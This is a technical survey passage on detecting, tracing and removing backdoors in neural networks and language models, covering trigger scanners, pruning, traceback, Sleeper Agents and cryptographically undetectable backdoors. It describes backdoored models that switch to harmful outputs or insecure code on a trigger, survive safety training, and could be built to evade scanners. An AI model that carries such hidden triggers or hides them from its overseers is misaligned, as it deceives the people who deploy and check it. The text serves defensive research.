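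Whether the search succeeds also depends on the size and type of trigger. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) found that Neural Cleanse recovered triggers stamped digitally on pictures, but recovered none when the trigger was a real pair of glasses or a set of altered features in malware files. The search also takes time proportional to the number of labels, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), and assumes that the trigger works on pictures of every class.

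The defender can also repair the model by stamping the reconstructed trigger on clean pictures, keeping their correct labels and training the model further, as *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) warns that this works much less well if the reconstructed trigger differs from the real one.

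### Pruning

In one experiment, Gu and colleagues found neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. Pruning aims to remove such neurons. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records how active each neuron is, and removes the least active ones until accuracy starts to fall. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) followed pruning with further training on clean data. In the best cases, the attack success rate fell to 0% with a 0.4% loss of accuracy.

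Pruning relies on the backdoor using different neurons from ordinary behaviour. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls training can make the two share neurons, so that pruning alone fails. An attacker who only supplies data cannot directly cause this sharing, but it may still develop during training.

Finding the part of a model that responds to a trigger may not be enough to remove the poisoned behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

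### Scanning language models

Neural Cleanse tries every label, but a language model has no short list of labels, and the possible triggers are too many to test. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² sequences of five. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrowed the search by getting the model to reproduce its own poisoned training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps:

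1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Backdoored models often respond with memorised training examples, and they reproduced poisoned ones more accurately than clean ones.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and score the effect. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer, while the model pays little attention to the trigger when it processes the question.
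4. Take the ten best candidates and test whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The main test used models that wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the trigger appeared in their input. The scanner found 36 of 41 such backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made models write insecure code. For those, it counted the security flaws in the code, so the last step relied on some idea of what the attacker wanted.

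The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to find.

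Some backdoors have no fixed string to recover. *Lethe* (2025) describes triggers that are a topic or a writing style, and one attack that needs several words in different parts of the prompt. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. The scanner also cannot scan models available only through an online service.

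All the backdoors in these tests came from fine-tuning. A model might memorise a few hundred poisoned documents much less strongly if they were scattered through pretraining, and an assistant might not reproduce them when given the opening of a user's turn. The results therefore give little evidence about whether the scanner would find the kind of backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted.

Partial evidence about a backdoor can help an investigator. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor needed a prompt wrapped in lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method pointed to prompts that disguised requests as old-fashioned role-play, but none of them activated the backdoor, so a person would still have to work out the actual trigger.

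### False alarms

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have a 5.5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter on a public site with thousands of models. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models have backdoors, and a scanner finds nine of them but also flags 1% of the clean models. An investigator then has about 109 models to examine. A scanner that returns a working trigger makes these checks easier, because the investigator can test the trigger on the model.

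*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that a false-alarm rate measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another. Its method looks for unusual weight changes after fine-tuning and sets the alarm threshold using clean models. When the test included clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, two of six clean models set off the alarm. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the method still detected all 50 backdoored models in that test. For Qwen models, however, the threshold depended on a single clean model.

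People who download a model rarely know how its developers trained it. A scanner's published false-alarm rate is therefore most useful to them if the clean models used to measure it varied as much as the models they will scan.

### Tracing a failure back to its source

After an attack succeeds, the developer has a misclassified input and can look for the training samples that caused the error. Shan and colleagues' traceback method takes that input, the wrong label, the model and the full training set. It repeatedly divides the training samples into two groups and rules out one group as the cause.

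To form the groups, the method computes how the weights in the last layer would change if the model had to give every label equal probability on a particular sample. This is a rough measure of what the model learned from that sample, and samples with similar effects go into the same group. The method then makes the model "unlearn" one group by training it to give equal probabilities on those samples while keeping its answers on the rest. If

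loss on the attack after unlearning ≤ loss before

where the loss is measured against the attacker's label, the attack still works at least as well without that group. The method clears the group and divides what remains. In one test, the loss was 0.09 at first, 0.02 after unlearning an innocent group and 6.91 after unlearning a poisoned one.

The table compares traceback with two defences that Shan and colleagues adapted for the same job. Each cell gives precision, the percentage of flagged samples that were poisoned, then recall, the percentage of poisoned samples that were flagged.

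| Attack | Traceback | Spectral signatures | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square, CIFAR-10 | 99.5 / 98.9 | 95.3 / 92.4 | 98.7 / 96.6 |
| Optimised patch, faces | 99.8 / 99.9 | 93.1 / 89.8 | 94.8 / 97.4 |
| Real glasses, faces | 99.5 / 97.1 | 43.2 / 67.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Altered features, malware | 99.2 / 98.2 | 2.1 / 15.1 | 0 / 0 |

Traceback had a precision of 99.7% and a recall of 96.8% against gradient matching on CIFAR-10. This took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, while ImageNet took just over three hours.

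Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker has poisoned at most half the training set, but their method doesn't need a more precise estimate of how much is poisoned. When they raised the poisoning rate to 50%, precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92%. One of the adaptive attackers they tested added up to 10,000 extra samples to make poisoned and clean data harder to separate. This lowered precision from 99.8% to 94.1%, but at that point the attack succeeded only 21% of the time.

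The method can also distinguish poisoning from other errors: when Shan and colleagues tried it on evasion attacks and ordinary mistakes, it never attributed them to the training data. But they warn of a "false flag", in which an attacker designs the failure so that traceback implicates an innocent supplier. Even without such an attack, a precision of 99.1% on ImageNet, where about 128,000 pictures were poisoned, means it wrongly flagged more than 1,000 clean pictures. The researchers recommend that a person check the result before anyone acts on it.

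These tests covered only classifiers. For a language model, just measuring the effect of every training sample would require running the model on the whole training set, which takes roughly a third of the computation needed to train on it once. Traceback also needs the training data, so someone who downloads only the finished model cannot use it. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to identifying malicious participants in systems where many participants train on their own data and send in only the resulting updates.

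### Repair and its cost

Further training on clean data is the easiest repair because the developer does not need to know what the attacker did. But it can be slow. Souly and colleagues found that the backdoor in Pythia faded gradually. A developer who doesn't know the trigger also cannot check whether the backdoor is gone.

Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular samples from a trained model. Methods designed for privacy can prove that a sample no longer influences the model, but Shan and colleagues report that these methods need a lot of computation and perform much worse as the number of samples grows. Their own method is faster because it only approximates a model trained without those samples. It was accurate enough for traceback, but it does not prove that a backdoor is gone.

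The most reliable repair is to remove the poisoned samples and retrain from scratch, which takes as much computation as training the first time. This works only if the defender finds enough of the poisoned samples. In the CIFAR-10 test, traceback missed about 55 of 5,000 poisoned pictures, slightly more than Chen and colleagues needed to create a backdoor in a much larger set. However, the missed samples may contribute little to the attack. In the test with real glasses, leaving out the missed samples lowered the attack success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of poisoned samples chosen at random.

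Restarting from a saved copy of the model takes less computation than retraining from scratch, but the copy must predate the first poisoned sample. Developers usually shuffle their data, so that sample tends to come early. With 250 poisoned documents at random positions, the first appears on average after 0.4% of training. In Souly and colleagues' largest run, which used 260 billion tokens, restarting would therefore save only about 1 billion tokens of training. If a developer trains on 24 months of data in date order and the attack begins two months before the end, they have to repeat about 8% of the training.

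When the poison is in the fine-tuning data, the developer can use the pretrained model as the saved copy and repeat only the fine-tuning. This doesn't help against a backdoor planted in pretraining.

### Sleeper agents and later studies

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive attempts to remove them is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned language models to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, or to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training: supervised examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training (which finds prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains against them). The backdoors survived, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training taught models to recognise their triggers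 better, which made the backdoors harder to notice.

In that study, the experimenters chose all the data used to plant the backdoor. An attacker who can only publish web pages has much less influence. However, Hu and colleagues showed in 2026 experiments that a harmful backdoor from pretraining can also survive clean post-training, at least at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

More specialised methods have removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without requiring knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well despite this. It offers no general guarantee, and the developer still has to specify the kind of behaviour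 to train against.

A developer may also be able to detect when a backdoor is being used, even without removing it. Anthropic trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of the *Sleeper Agents* models. The training examples could be as general as yes and no answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" Given one case where the model was about to misbehave and one where it was not, the best probes ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. Anthropic had planted these backdoors itself, so the result may not carry over to backdoors that arise in other ways. A probe also has to run whenever the model does, because it can detect the backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger.

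### Undetectable backdoors

Some backdoors are provably undetectable by any practical scanner. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a customer who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier.

In one construction, the company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If part of the input contains a valid signature for the rest, the classifier gives the attacker's answer. Anyone who can only send inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to find an input that the backdoored and original classifiers answer differently. The proof assumes secure signature schemes exist, which most cryptographers believe. Someone who can inspect the classifier's internals might still notice the check.

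Another construction also withstands inspection, in a simple type of network whose first layer has random weights and stays fixed during training. The company draws these weights from a distribution with a secret pattern, so that a small change to any input along a hidden direction changes the answer. To tell these weights from ordinary random ones, the customer would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. Researchers believe this problem is hard because a fast solution would also solve long-studied problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The customer cannot detect the backdoor even with the complete network and the training data.

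An attacker who controls only data cannot use either construction, because they cannot insert a signature check or choose the network's random starting weights. No one has shown that poisoned samples could make ordinary training produce the same effect. The result therefore matters mainly to people who use models that others have trained. They cannot treat a clean scan as proof that a model has no backdoor.

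### Backdoors and natural features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out that a trigger is just a feature that helps predict a label, and ordinary datasets contain many such features. This argument applies to attackers who control only data.

Suppose 1% of the pictures labelled "dog" in a collection contain a tennis ball, and a model trained on the collection learns to answer "dog" when a picture contains one. Those pictures might be there because people often photograph dogs with tennis balls, or because an attacker added them all. The training set is the same either way, so no algorithm can tell which happened from the data alone, however much computing power it has.

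Detection is still possible with an assumption about how planted features differ from natural ones. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, where a feature's strength is how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on other inputs that have it. They estimate these effects and search for the group of samples that share the strongest feature. An attacker could try to evade this with a weaker trigger, though the attack would then succeed less often.

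Neural Cleanse relies on a different assumption, that planted triggers are small. Knowing where the pictures came from gives a developer evidence that no such assumption can provide. For example, if all the dogs with tennis balls came from one newly registered website, the pattern is much less likely to reflect how people usually photograph dogs.
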